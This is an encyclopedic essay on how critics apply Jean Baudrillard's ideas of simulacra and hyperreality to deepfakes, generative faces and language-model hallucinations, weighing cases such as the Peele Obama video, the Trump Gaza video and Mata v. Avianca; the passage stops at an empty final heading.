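# Jean Baudrillard in debates about generative AI and deepfakes

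## The ideas that AI critics take from Baudrillard

Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007) was a French sociologist and philosopher who wrote more than fifty books, many of them about how consumer goods and the mass media affect people's sense of reality. His first books, *The System of Objects* (1968) and *The Consumer Society* (1970), treat consumption as a kind of language. A sports car has a use and a price, but it also has what he called sign-value, because it marks its owner's standing. It gets this meaning from its place among other goods, much as a word gets its meaning from its place among other words. Advertising, fashion and television multiply such signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard* places his decisive turn in the mid-1970s, when he came to think that codes, models and images had replaced production as the organising form of society. AI critics draw on his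 work from this point on because it gives them a vocabulary for things made from models, which is how generative AI makes pictures and sentences.

Critics have applied Baudrillard's ideas mainly to deepfakes, large language models and AI slop. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text to predict and generate text. AI slop is low-effort AI-generated text, images or video published in bulk, usually to attract attention. Smith (2025), in *Applied Baudrillard*, reads deepfakes and virtual worlds as evidence of Baudrillard's foresight, and contributors to the specialist journal *Baudrillard Now* (2026) continue to connect his simulacra with AI. Herranz Andújar (2026), however, argues in *Ontología sacrificial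 y teoría de la ilusión* that writers who take single ideas from Baudrillard break the links between those ideas and so distort their meaning.

### Simulation, the map and Disneyland

For Baudrillard, a simulacrum is a sign or image that works without an original behind it. Simulation uses a model or code to produce something that counts as real, whereas representation copies something that already exists. Baudrillard (1988) uses an example from Littré's French dictionary to distinguish simulation from pretending, in a text from *Selected Writings* that first appeared in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). Someone who feigns an illness goes to bed and claims to be ill, while someone who simulates an illness produces some of the symptoms. Feigning leaves the line between sick and healthy intact, and a competent doctor may detect it. Simulation makes the doctor's judgment difficult because the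 symptoms are present, so neither "ill" nor "not ill" quite fits.

Baudrillard's most quoted example comes from a very short story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map so detailed that it covers the whole territory. The empire declines and the map decays, until only a few shreds of it survive in the deserts. Baudrillard reverses the story, so that today the map comes first and the shreds rotting in the desert are shreds of the territory. He calls this the precession of simulacra, meaning that the model now comes before the reality it seems to describe. The result is hyperreality, a condition in which nobody can any longer tell real from copy. He defines the hyperreal as "the generation by models of a real without origin or reality". A few lines later he says that even the inverted fable is useless, because it still contains a map and a territory, and the difference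 between them has disappeared.

Alan N. Shapiro gives a fairly sober version of precession in *Hypermodernism, Hyperreality, Posthumanism*. He argues that models change the real and become a large part of it, so it would be naive to expect the physical world to stay as it was. A school ranking, for example, begins as a description of good schools, but after some years head teachers run their schools to fit it.

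Baudrillard's own example is a bombing in Italy. It could be the work of left-wing extremists, a provocation by the far right, a centrist plot to discredit both, or a police scheme to win support for tougher security. All these explanations were circulating before the explosion, and he thinks that proof about this particular bomb does not stop people from producing competing interpretations. Facts, he writes, "arise at the intersection of the models". This is a plausible account of how the public receives such events. But somebody did plant the bomb, and Baudrillard moves rather easily from claiming that proof fails to settle an argument to claiming that all the explanations are equally true.

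Baudrillard accepts the familiar critique that Disneyland sells an idealised miniature of America, but he argues that this covers for something else. The park presents itself as imaginary so that visitors will believe the world outside its gates is real, although in his view Los Angeles and the America around it are now hyperreal themselves. Similarly, having a special place for being childish implies that people elsewhere are adults. Disneyland is therefore a means of "saving the reality principle", and by the same argument, anything openly marked as fake makes unmarked things somewhat more credible.

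### Phases of the image and orders of simulacra

Baudrillard proposed two numbered schemes, and writers on AI regularly confuse them. One of them, the phases of the image, describes how an image relates to reality. He gives no everyday examples of the phases, but they are easy to supply.

1. The image reflects a reality. A passport photograph does this.
2. It distorts a reality. An advertiser's photograph of a hamburger, plumped up and varnished, misrepresents a hamburger that one can nonetheless go and buy.
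3. It hides the absence of a reality. A jar of sauce carries the portrait of the grandmother who devised the recipe, and there never was a grandmother.
4. It has no relation to any reality. The castles in a fantasy game derive from the castles in earlier games, and no player asks which castle they depict.

Baudrillard places the decisive break between the second phase and the third, when signs that hide something give way to signs that hide the fact that there is nothing. People can correct a distorted picture as long as there is an original to compare it with. His example is the Byzantine iconoclasts, who destroyed religious images. He argues that people could live with a poor likeness of God, but that the iconoclasts despaired because they suspected there was nothing behind the icons.

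In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), Baudrillard sets out a history of three orders of simulacra. In the first, counterfeit, which is dominant from the Renaissance to the industrial revolution, a craftsman imitates an original, for example by working stucco to look like cloth or wood. In the second, industrial production, a factory makes identical objects, none of which is the original of the others. In the third, simulation, objects and their variations derive from a model or code. *The Structural Revolution of Value*, a section of the same book, describes how signs in this third order lose the tie to a "real" content that once gave them weight, and exchange freely among themselves, much like money that no longer stands for gold.

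In *The Transparency of Evil* (1990, in English 1993), Baudrillard adds a fourth stage, which he calls fractal, viral or radiant. Cyborg Anthropology's *Fractal Product* quotes the key sentence, in which this stage has "no point of reference at all" and value radiates in all directions. It is strictly a fourth stage of value, but readers count it as a fourth order because Baudrillard had paired each of his three orders with a law of value. Signs at this stage spread by contagion, with no code governing how they relate to one another.

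When AI commentators write of a "fourth-order simulacrum", they usually mean the fourth phase instead, an image with no relation to any reality. For example, simulacra's *The Desert of the Real*, an anonymous website, lists the four phases (reflection, mask, mask of absence and pure simulacrum) under a heading that refers to four orders of simulacra.

Baudrillard's own wording invites the confusion between the phases of the image and the orders of simulacra. In the passage on the phases, he assigns the first image to the "order" of sacrament, the second to that of malefice and the third to that of sorcery, and soon afterwards he calls Disneyland a third-order simulation. He also says the Borges map has the charm of "second-order simulacra", though a drawn double of a territory would seem to belong to the first order, the counterfeit. He did not defend his history of the orders very hard either.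 In an interview printed with *Forget Foucault*, he told Sylvère Lotringer that he did not believe the three orders held up.

Still, the two claims need different evidence. The claim that a picture belongs to the fourth phase is about that picture, and one can argue it by looking for an original. The fourth order concerns how signs circulate through a whole society, so no single picture could establish it.

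### Symbolic exchange and the perfect crime

Baudrillard thought that simulation destroys symbolic exchange, by which he meant reciprocal, lived relations such as gift-giving. He took the idea from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who described societies in which a gift obliges the receiver to give in return, and from Georges Bataille, who held that spending and waste are more basic to human life than saving and usefulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of an "uninterrupted cycle of giving and receiving" and his example of two people exchanging looks. A ring in a shop window is a sign, which a buyer can price and compare with other rings. Once one person gives it to another, it becomes symbolic in Baudrillard's sense, because it is now part of their relationship and no other ring can replace it.

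Scholars disagree about how important symbolic exchange is to Baudrillard's later work. Herranz Andújar treats it as the foundation of everything Baudrillard wrote, arguing that the cycle of giving, receiving and returning keeps a thing from becoming a separate value that people can trade against other values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more critical, finding nostalgia for premodern societies in the idea and "sinister implications" in the praise of sacrifice that goes with it. It also reports that Baudrillard had given up the search for a revolutionary alternative by the early 1980s.

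Baudrillard later used the term "the perfect crime" for the elimination of the real world by completing and verifying everything in it. In *The Perfect Crime* (1996; French original 1995), he redefines simulation as the project of destroying the world's illusion to leave an absolutely real world in its place. He treats illusion as a good thing, and means by it that things never quite coincide with themselves and never appear all at once. He gives the example of starlight, which would make the night sky unbearably bright if it travelled at infinite speed, because every star would be present simultaneously.

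Baudrillard therefore concludes that "there is no crisis of reality". He says that reality multiplies like an animal species that has lost its predators. In *AI's Perfect Crime*, Debrix (2024) quotes a later formula from *Passwords* (2000), the "extermination of the world by way of its ultimate verification". Baudrillard adds that the crime never quite succeeds, because appearances always leave traces.

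These texts support two readings of simulation. In the popular reading, fakes become indistinguishable from real things. *With AI, We're Now Fully in Baudrillard's Hyperreality* (Kperogi, 2025) similarly describes the authentic giving way to the synthetic and the line between them blurring. In the other reading, code replaces reciprocal human relations, and it hardly matters whether anyone is fooled. For example, customers don't mistake a bank's automated birthday greeting for a message from a friend, but they can't return the gesture.

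The popular reading has a basis in Baudrillard's passage about simulated illness, which is about losing the difference between true and false. But the reading fits *The Perfect Crime* badly, because the problem in that book is too much reality, and better detection of fakes would be one more act of verification. The readings also call for different tests. An experiment can show whether people can tell a synthetic face from a photograph, but it would not test the second reading, which depends on what happens to obligation and reply between people once a system handles the exchange.

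### What Baudrillard wrote about AI

Baudrillard wrote scattered pages about intelligent machines from the 1980s on. Three remarks attributed to him, some better attested than others, now circulate widely: that AI lacks artifice, that it offers a spectacle of thought, and that it is a final solution to thinking.

Of the ideas AI critics take from Baudrillard, the spectacle of thought has the strongest basis in his own writing. In *America*, Baudrillard (1986) says that people at word processors are fascinated by "the spectacle of the brain and its workings". *Video World and Fractal Subject* (1988) extends the point to intelligent machines. He suggests that people dream of such machines because they secretly doubt their own intelligence, or because they are collapsing under the weight of a monstrous and useless intelligence and would like to hand it over. They get "just a performance, a set-up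 of thinking" in return, and they would rather watch that than think. The same essay argues that a factory worker is separate from his machine and so can be alienated by it, whereas the user of a terminal forms a single circuit with it, and the question of whether he is free no longer arises. Baudrillard wonders whether AI succeeds because it relieves people of that question.

Baudrillard's biographers Nicol and Fantin (2025), in *Jean Baudrillard Predicted AI 30 Years Ago*, trace the phrase "spectacle of thought" to *The Transparency of Evil* (1990) and *The Perfect Crime* (1995). In their summary, he saw AI as a mental prosthesis that lets people put off thinking forever, and he expected only one difference between people and machines to last, which was that machines take no pleasure in what they do. They treat these ideas as prophecy, as their title shows, but he was writing in the era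 of fax machines, answering machines and Minitel, a pre-internet French online service, and his remarks are far more about people in front of screens than about how any AI system works.

The line that AI is sad because it lacks artifice and therefore intelligence is usually attributed to *Cool Memories* (1987), a book of aphorisms, though this attribution is less secure than the others. The idea is at least consistent with *The Perfect Crime*, where Baudrillard fears a drift towards "a state of pure operational intelligence" and contrasts this with a kind of thinking that plays with appearances.

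In *Passwords* (2000), Baudrillard applies the phrase "final solution" to the world, arguing that to perfect the world is to finish it, and so to give it a final solution. Debrix extends the argument to present-day AI, which he sees as the culmination of a human wish to verify everything.

Baudrillard came nearest to that position in *The Intelligence of Evil or the Lucidity Pact* (2004). According to *Artificial Intelligence in Jean Baudrillard's The Intelligence of Evil*, an Italian study of the book, AI helps to bring about what he calls integral reality, a world made transparent so that nothing escapes control. In this reading, the project fails partly because people want to resist it and partly because its own mechanisms undo it. The Institute of Network Cultures' *On Artificial Stupidity and Evil Resistance* reports his remark that the surest result of AI's tyranny is a new, artificial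 kind of stupidity, spread across screens and computer networks.

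## Deepfakes as copies without an original

Baudrillard entered the discussion of deepfakes through fake news. In *Simulacra in the Age of Social Media*, Morris (2020) called him the prophet of fake news and argued that invented stories on Facebook continue what Baudrillard described in the 1980s with television and advertising in mind. Morris puts the slogans of Donald Trump and the Brexit campaign in the fourth phase of the image, which has no relation to any reality, because people judge the slogans by how well they fit their existing picture of the world. He gives deepfakes only a few sentences, warning that even video evidence is no longer trustworthy, but later writers made them their main example.

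Morris also points out that Baudrillard himself used a quotation without an original. *Simulacra and Simulation* opens with a saying about simulacra that he credits to Ecclesiastes, but nothing like it appears there.

The argument about deepfakes usually starts from how the software works. Conte's *Mockumentality* (2019) describes the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network generates images, the other measures how far they are from real photographs, and the first then generates new ones. Goodfellow and his colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. After enough rounds, the first network has learned the statistical regularities of the photographs and can produce a face that fits them without reproducing any one photograph. According to the argument, the resulting picture copies nothing because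 nobody sat for it.

Graham Meikle's book *Deepfakes* (2022) calls deepfakes copies without an original. This is very nearly Baudrillard's definition of a simulacrum. Nello Barile, a media sociologist in Milan, notes with some surprise that Meikle never cites Baudrillard.

The phrase "copies without an original" combines the claim that an image depicts no particular person with the claim that it does not derive from pictures of particular people. The first claim can hold without the second, just as a character in a novel may depict no particular person but still be based on people the novelist knows.

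### The Obama video and the face of nobody

In April 2018 a video circulated online in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. About halfway through, the screen split to show the filmmaker Jordan Peele speaking the words. Conte explains that the makers had merged Peele's lips with real footage of Obama's face. The video therefore had originals in Obama himself, the footage of him and Peele's mouth. It belongs to Baudrillard's second phase, in which an image distorts a reality, and a doubtful viewer could have looked up what Obama really said. The joke also depends on viewers recognising Obama. Most harmful deepfakes likewise depend on a real person, such as a chief executive whose voice a fraudster imitates.

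Baudrillard's remarks on Disneyland fit this video better than the fourth phase. The video ends with advice to viewers to rely on trusted news sources. By exposing one fake so thoroughly, it encourages the belief that what those sources show is real.

The website This Person Does Not Exist is a harder case. It uses StyleGAN, a program from the chipmaker Nvidia, to produce an endless series of new faces that belong to nobody. The first claim therefore holds, but the second fails because the program learned what skin, hair and noses look like from photographs of real people.

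*This Person (Probably) Exists*, a paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Recovering Real Faces from Face-Generation ML System* (2021), tests whether generated faces are really new. Its method detects when a generated face shares an identity with someone in the training photographs, even though it matches no single photograph. The method worked across several collections of faces and several ways of training the network. A person who appears too often in the data is exposed even if the data are otherwise diverse. The blog's headline goes further than the abstract, which describes matching a face to an identity rather than rebuilding anyone's photograph. Still, the result counts against the claim that such a face comes from nowhere.

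It is also doubtful whether a generated face that belongs to no real person counts as a deepfake, since it doesn't falsify anyone's words or actions. The example that best fits the slogan "copies without an original" is therefore a marginal case of a deepfake.

The phase of a generated face depends on how people use it. Visitors to the website know from its name that the face is generated, so they don't ask who it is, and the face is close to the fourth phase. If someone then uses it as the profile picture of an invented recruiter, it moves to the third phase, even though the file is unchanged, because it now hides the fact that there is no recruiter. Explaining how the software made an image is therefore not enough to settle its phase.

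### The dispute over phases

Smith nevertheless puts deepfakes in the fourth phase, which he calls the highest stage of simulation. He argues that people who want to unmask deepfakes assume there is a truth behind the surface. That assumption works for images that distort something but fails for pictures of people who never lived, because there is no truth behind them to find.

This is a fair point about invented people, but Smith's definition of a deepfake also covers videos that replace someone's likeness with that of a real person, living or dead. Unmasking works on those videos, and Peele did it in the middle of his own.

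Smith also argues, without relying on invented faces, that a campaign against deception misses what is wrong with deepfakes, because they are media for what Baudrillard called the mass. In Baudrillard's view, electronic media did not extend social life but dissolved it into this mass, which prefers spectacle to meaning and shows itself only in opinion surveys. Smith reads Baudrillard as concerned with the loss of symbolic exchange, the reciprocal relations that simulation replaces. He complains that most people who cite Baudrillard think the problem was where the real ends and the virtual begins.

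Smith is closer to Baudrillard here than the writers he criticises are. However, his argument would apply equally well to a genuine broadcast, because viewers can't reply to the real Obama on television either. And if the contrast between real and virtual is the wrong thing to focus on, a deepfake's lack of an original matters less than Smith suggests.

In *Baudrillard Now*, François Debrix criticizes many scholars for stopping at the third phase and continuing to imagine a fake video set against a real world in which the original still exists. He thinks this view comforts them because it suggests that people still control what their machines make. In his view, deepfakes "pave the way" to the fourth phase, where comparing a fake with an original no longer means anything.

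This argument has two problems. The only writer on deepfakes whom Debrix quotes here is Meikle, and if Barile is right that Meikle never cites Baudrillard, Meikle can hardly have stopped at the third of Baudrillard's phases. The third phase also doesn't quite fit, because a scholar who believes that the original still exists somewhere has stopped at the second. In the third, there is already nothing behind the image. Debrix and Smith both make the dispute harder to follow by speaking of "orders" or "stages" while quoting the phases.

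Debrix observes, more persuasively, that insisting on a real world can be a way to avoid asking what people have handed over to machines. That may be true of some scholars, but it does not show that the distinction between a fake and its original has lost its meaning. People who appear in deepfakes against their will have good reason to insist on that distinction.

### Pornography and the Trump Gaza video

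Barile (2026) draws on an argument of Baudrillard's that the others don't discuss. In *Seduction* (1979), Baudrillard argued that pornography is not seductive because it shows too much. The camera moves so close that it leaves no distance and no room for imagination. Barile thinks deepfakes partly reverse this, because older pornography aimed at transparency, whereas a swapped face brings back the mask and some uncertainty about whom one is looking at. He makes a similar point about films that use AI to make Harrison Ford look young again, with Ford's consent. Baudrillard reportedly said that AI is sad because it lacks artifice, and Barile suggests that here it has recovered some.

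This argument is ingenious, but it describes the viewer's uncertainty, which the woman whose face someone has used does not share. Barile mentions the misogyny of the apps that made such videos easy to produce, but his account of masks and mystery hardly accommodates it. The sites he describes feature famous actresses, so their appeal depends on a recognisable original.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, gives a better account of the harm. He argues that pornographic deepfakes spread a view of women as interchangeable, with faces and bodies that anyone may swap. False belief is a lesser problem, because viewers can usually work out that a film star did not make a pornographic film. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not stop the videos from spreading this view of women. Smith also thinks that deception is the wrong thing to worry about, but Habgood-Coote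 reaches that conclusion without giving up the difference between a real woman and a picture of her.

Barile's other main example is the Trump Gaza video, which he calls a colossal deepfake and a manifesto for the ambitions of the Israeli and global right. On 4 February 2025 Trump proposed moving the Palestinians out of Gaza, at least temporarily, and building a "Riviera of the Middle East" there. Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, two Israeli-born filmmakers in the United States, were trying out an AI program called Arcana and took the proposal as their subject. According to NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators*, they aimed to make the video in eight hours and finished it on 6 February. Vromen posted it on Instagram and took it down after about three hours.

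Barile writes that the White House website reposted the video, but news reports place it on Trump's own social media accounts. He posted it on his network Truth Social at 11:51 p.m. on 25 February, according to FOX 13 News' *Trump shares apparent AI video offering 'what's next' for Gaza* (2025). The fact-checker Schenk (2025), in *AI 'Trump Gaza' Video Published On Donald Trump's Official Social Media*, also found it on his Instagram and Facebook accounts. The Express Tribune's *Trump faces backlash over AI video of Gaza* (2025) reported that it had more than 10.5 million views on Instagram by the next morning. Some commenters wondered whether someone had hacked the president.

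The video begins with rubble, then shows beaches, yachts, bearded belly dancers, a shower of banknotes and an enormous golden statue of Trump. Schenk ran it through a detection tool, which scored it at 99.7 and judged it likely to be AI-generated. The clip is unlikely to have convinced anyone that the resort existed, though Avital said in BBC News' *Creator of viral AI Trump Gaza video warns of possible dangers* that it highlighted AI's power to make highly convincing fakes.

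The video's meaning changed when Trump posted it without a caption. Its makers called it satire, but on his accounts the same 33 seconds looked like an advertisement. Vromen told NBC News that they had made it with "mixed intentions", and he also thought Trump's plan was forward-looking. The Jerusalem Post reports that Avital called the plan a "megalomaniac idea" and thought satire depended on the context people brought to it.

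The fourth phase describes this poorly, because the video shows three real men, Trump, Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu, and illustrates a real proposal about a real place. Baudrillard's precession of simulacra comes closer, since the picture of the resort precedes any resort, but the same is true of a property developer's brochure. For precession in Baudrillard's sense, the picture would have to start shaping what happens in Gaza, and Barile does not show that it did. He is more convincing when he treats the video as a manifesto, which people can support or oppose without being deceived.

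### Masks, casts and faked photographs

Neither Conte nor Habgood-Coote names Baudrillard, though Habgood-Coote uses the phrase "perfect simulacra". They use older examples to explain much of what the Baudrillardians want to explain.

Conte begins with the Greek word *prosopon*, which means both face and mask. Roman nobles kept wax likenesses of their ancestors at home, and actors wore them at family funerals, where people treated them as the faces of the dead. Much later, Madame Tussaud's portraits of guillotined celebrities came from reworked clay models, but she encouraged visitors to think they came from casts of the heads, taken immediately after execution. In Conte's account, such objects were convincing because people believed a mechanical process had produced them without an artist's interference. This belief was often false, and it carried over to photography.

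His most useful case is the French artist Raphaël Fabre. In 2017 Fabre modelled his own head in 3D software, starting from a cube, and submitted the result as the photograph for his national identity card. The authorities accepted it. The portrait depicts a real man, even though no camera took it. This makes it different from a face on This Person Does Not Exist, which is generated from thousands of photographs but depicts nobody. Calling both images copies without an original would hide that difference.

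Conte expects that people who used to trust any realistic image will come to mistrust all of them, a condition he calls mockumentality. This explains the loss of trust more simply than hyperreality does. People used to infer that a camera had taken a realistic picture, and they no longer can. This change doesn't require reality itself to have disappeared.

Habgood-Coote argues against what he calls the epistemic apocalypse, the story that deepfakes are unprecedented, will ruin people's ability to know things, and have only technological remedies. The best argument for this story comes from the philosopher Regina Rini, who holds that recordings act as a backstop for what people say, because a witness who may be on video has a reason to tell the truth. On her account, viewers used to learn from a video much as they learn from seeing, without having to trust anyone. Once deepfakes are possible,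 viewers must trust whoever made the video, and recordings no longer act as a backstop.

Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were relying on people all along. A press photograph is good evidence because photographers and editors work under rules and punish those who break them. Deepfakes weaken this arrangement, but other kinds of cheating had already weakened it. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert posed actors, replaced their heads with those of Communards and sold the results as pictures of atrocities. Footage of the Spanish-American War in 1898 included naval battles staged with toy boats. That year the editor of a photography magazine remarked that everybody faked.

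Manipulated news pictures probably became less common after the 1930s, mainly because of changing professional standards rather than camera technology. Journalists had begun to treat "faker" as an insult by the late 1890s, and press photographers gradually adopted the same standard.

Morris agrees with Habgood-Coote that the present trouble is not new, but he sees a long slide from images that reflect reality to images that have nothing to do with it. If faking was common in the 1890s and rarer forty years later, images can also move back toward reflecting reality. A follower of Baudrillard could answer that images from the honest period only looked more objective. Habgood-Coote provides some support for this by noting that film manufacturers calibrated their products for white skin until the 1980s, so even careful photographs misrepresented darker faces. But people could notice that error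 by looking at the faces, and manufacturers could correct it, so it belongs to Baudrillard's second phase, in which images distort reality.

### Spotting a fake

Part of Habgood-Coote's case has dated. He describes the deepfakes of 2022 as mostly very clumsy, citing one in which Volodymyr Zelensky's head sits off-centre on a neck of a different colour. He says a convincing deepfake took large sets of images, a powerful computer and often a skilled impersonator who already looked like the target. By early 2025, two filmmakers could aim to produce the whole Gaza video in eight hours. Fake still images of faces became convincing earlier, and in 2021 the abstract of *This Person (Probably) Exists* described them as able to fool human observers. Habgood-Coote's argument about professional rules still holds, because it never depended on fakes being easy to spot.

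Conte also reasonably objects to experiments that compare human viewers with automated detectors, such as one that Matthew Groh and colleagues published in 2022. The human subjects had no training. Their scores therefore show how well an ordinary person judges an unfamiliar clip, but are little evidence of how well a picture editor would do, who knows what to look for and can telephone the photographer. Conte mentions other aids, such as software that examines a file's metadata, or stamps that record where and when someone took a picture. The networks that make deepfakes can also help to detect them, though he expects deepfake makers and detectors to keep catching up with each other.

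Better detection would help less than one might hope, however, because people don't share only what they believe. Morris cites research on British social media users by the political scientist Andrew Chadwick and colleagues, which found that some people share news to entertain, please or upset others and seem not to care about its quality. In the 2016 American election, the twenty most popular fake stories on Facebook drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments, against 7.3 million for the twenty most popular real ones. Some of the people who responded to the fake stories were certainly taken in, but the figures can't show how many.

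## Language model text as simulacrum

Several writers argue that a language model's sentences are simulacra, much like a face that belongs to nobody, produced by a program that learned from photographs. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from patterns in earlier texts, so, according to the argument, the model's sentences refer to other sentences and never to the world.

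Lutostański (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Beyond Fiction*. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ten versions of a story about a Polish university teacher and compared them with a theory of fiction by Henrik Skov Nielsen, James Phelan and Richard Walsh. They treat fiction as an act of communication in which a sender intends to speak about something imaginary and the reader assumes that intention. Lutostański argues that Claude has no such intention, and that the person who typed the request isn't the sender either, because a prompt is not addressed to an audience. He concludes that the stories have the outward signs of fiction, such as plot and genre, without being fiction. He calls them fourth-order simulations, meaning the fourth phase of the image.

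Fiction is an awkward test of whether words refer to the world, since a novelist's characters usually don't refer to anyone either. The argument therefore depends mostly on Claude's lack of intention. Claude does differ from a novelist in this way, but Baudrillard's phases concern an image's relation to reality, whatever its maker meant. The choice of phase is also doubtful, because Lutostański writes that the stories "mask the absence of fiction itself", and masking an absence belongs to the third phase.

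### An invented citation

Factual text is a better test. A student might ask a chatbot for a study of sleep among night-shift nurses and receive an author, title, journal and page numbers for an article that nobody wrote. The surname may belong to someone who publishes on sleep, the journal may exist, and the title combines words that often occur together in such titles. Each part is likely given the others, so the reference looks right to a reader who knows the field. The model has learned the form of a reference from many real ones and can reproduce it whether or not the article exists.

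A hallucination is a fluent but false statement from a language model. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) lists two well-known legal examples. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyers who had cited them. In April 2025 Latham & Watkins, a law firm that represents Anthropic, used Claude to format the citations in a court filing. One citation pointed to a real article but gave the wrong title and authors.

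Latham's error belongs to Baudrillard's second phase because it distorted a real source that readers could still check. The invented decisions in *Mata* belong to the third because they hid the absence of any source. Neither error fits the fourth phase, in which nobody asks what a sign stands for, because citations are meant to be looked up, and in both cases the opposing side did so.

Some philosophers dislike the word "hallucination" because a model perceives nothing. They prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. This term is closer to the simulacrum argument, but it also makes the argument's limits easier to see, because a speaker who is indifferent to truth is still often right.

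### Hallucination and trolling

Banerjee (2026), in *Into the Hyperreal*, argues that hallucination and online trolling follow the same logic of simulation. A language model produces plausible text, and a troll uses ambiguity, irony and repetition to keep a provocation in circulation. In both cases, a statement gains authority mainly from its visibility on a platform and its fit with a genre, and little from evidence. Banerjee adds that corrections often fail to restore the link to reality because they enter the same circulation of signs.

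This describes trolling well. A troll wants a response, and an earnest correction is a response that also shows the original post to more people. Hallucination differs because the software gains nothing from being corrected. In *Mata*, the correction worked. The judge did not rely on the invented decisions. They still circulate in a sense, but lawyers now mention them as a warning and know they are fake.

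Banerjee draws on illustrative cases and earlier research. Such cases can show how a correction gets absorbed, but justifying the word "frequently" would require a count of corrections that failed and corrections that succeeded. The argument would be stronger for an invented reference that other authors copy from a published article. Each copy makes the reference look better established, and a correction to the first article reaches few of the people who copied it. Most readers have no equivalent of the opposing lawyers in court, who have a motive to check.

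Banerjee also assumes that hallucination is a structural feature of language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) defend a strong form of this claim in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They attribute hallucination to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, rather than to gaps in the data, and conclude that added safeguards can hide the problem but never remove it. Yet they propose "truth-constrained" designs that would withhold unfounded answers, so a structural cause is compatible with a remedy. Even an imperfect safeguard can help, since a program that looks up every citation before displaying it would catch many invented ones.

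*Survey of AI Hallucinations and Mitigation* (Thompson and Hashemi Tonekaboni, 2026), from the same conference, also takes this more practical approach to hallucination. It found that research on reducing hallucinations had risen sharply alongside the growth of large language models. More research does not prove that the methods work, but researchers can test each one.

### Whether words need the world

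In *ChatGPT*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) question the contrast between appearance and reality on which much criticism of chatbots depends. They find this contrast in the views of Yann LeCun and Blake Lemoine, who otherwise disagree. LeCun, of Meta, said that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative underneath, whatever the public thought. Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, took the fluent answers of its LaMDA system as a sign of sentience. Both men wanted to know what the system really was behind its appearance. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel trace this habit to Plato's cave, where prisoners mistake shadows for things, and also find it in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding the language.

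Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would drop the contrast and treat a chatbot's answer as the joint product of users, developers, companies and software. In their view, readers then make its meaning, as they do with any other text. Their ideas come from Nietzsche, Derrida and Barthes, and they never mention Baudrillard.

Their objection still bears on writers who use Baudrillard. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel quote Nietzsche's remark that in abolishing the true world "we have also abolished the apparent one". Anyone who calls a model's text a mere simulacrum needs some other kind of text to compare it with, and for Lutostański that is human storytelling. The objection bears less on Baudrillard himself, because he thought the difference between the map and the territory had disappeared.

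In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel goes further by drawing on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that words get their meaning from their differences from other words. A dictionary, for example, explains words only with more words. Gunkel argues that if a model's words refer only to other words, this is true of language in general and not a flaw specific to the model. Baudrillard would have had little reason to object, since he explained the meaning of a sports car in much the same way.

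However, a dictionary only helps someone who already knows what some of the words stand for. A child learns "hot" partly by feeling the heat of a stove. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel leave room for this, since they accept that things exist and deny only that any single foundation guarantees meaning. But they would also rather call a chatbot's output "text" than a "hallucination", which makes it hard to say what was wrong with the brief in *Mata*. The judge could ask whether the decisions cited in the brief existed without relying on a theory of appearances.

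A better reply to the simulacrum argument is that words can carry second-hand information about the world. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that language models model the world as people have recorded it in texts. "New York" occurs more often in writing than "Dayton, Ohio", and the gap reflects the difference in population fairly well. A system that learns patterns among words therefore also picks up facts about cities. Its sentences can be connected to the world even though it learns from earlier text. But nothing guarantees that any particular sentence is true, which is why an invented citation can appear right beside a correct one.

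Some generated text must also pass tests of correctness, regardless of how plausible it sounds. A user can run a program and see whether it gives the right answer. When AI systems produced computer-checked proofs in 2026, a separate program confirmed that each step followed from the rules, and it would have rejected a persuasive step that did not. Oliver Habryka cites a related example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in a comment on Janus's *Simulators* (2022), an online essay about what language models are. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes, so that "15" is followed by "3, 5". Nobody expects a model to factor enormous numbers this way, but the example shows that the right continuation can depend on arithmetic as well as on habits of wording.

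The original charge was that generated text need only be plausible, and a proof checker ignores plausibility. A follower of Baudrillard could still object that the checker only compares symbols with rules, so everything stays inside a code. That is true, and the checking even looks a little like his perfect crime, in which people verify everything. The more serious limit is that few of the things people ask for can be tested this way. No program can establish that a letter of condolence is right, for example. Citations fall in between, because it is easy to check that an article exists but much slower to check that it supports the claim.

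### Simulacra in AI research

AI researchers also use "simulacrum" for a character that a model plays. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters its simulacra, and compares the two to the laws of physics and the things that obey them. One model can therefore produce a villain and a detective in the same story without sharing either one's goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same distinction. This usage draws little on Baudrillard. Janus quotes *Simulacra and Simulation* once, but explains that the word "simulator" came naturally after hours of using GPT. Baudrillard used "simulacrum" for a sign without an original, whereas here it covers characters that may imitate real people. Milička even thinks the word unsuitable for characters that imitate nothing in our world, although Baudrillard would have used it for them.

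Baudrillard's phrases appear in text written by language models. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes role-play in which Claude referred to the "desert of the real" and traces the phrase through the film *The Matrix* to the English translation of *Simulacra and Simulation*.

### What Baudrillard predicted

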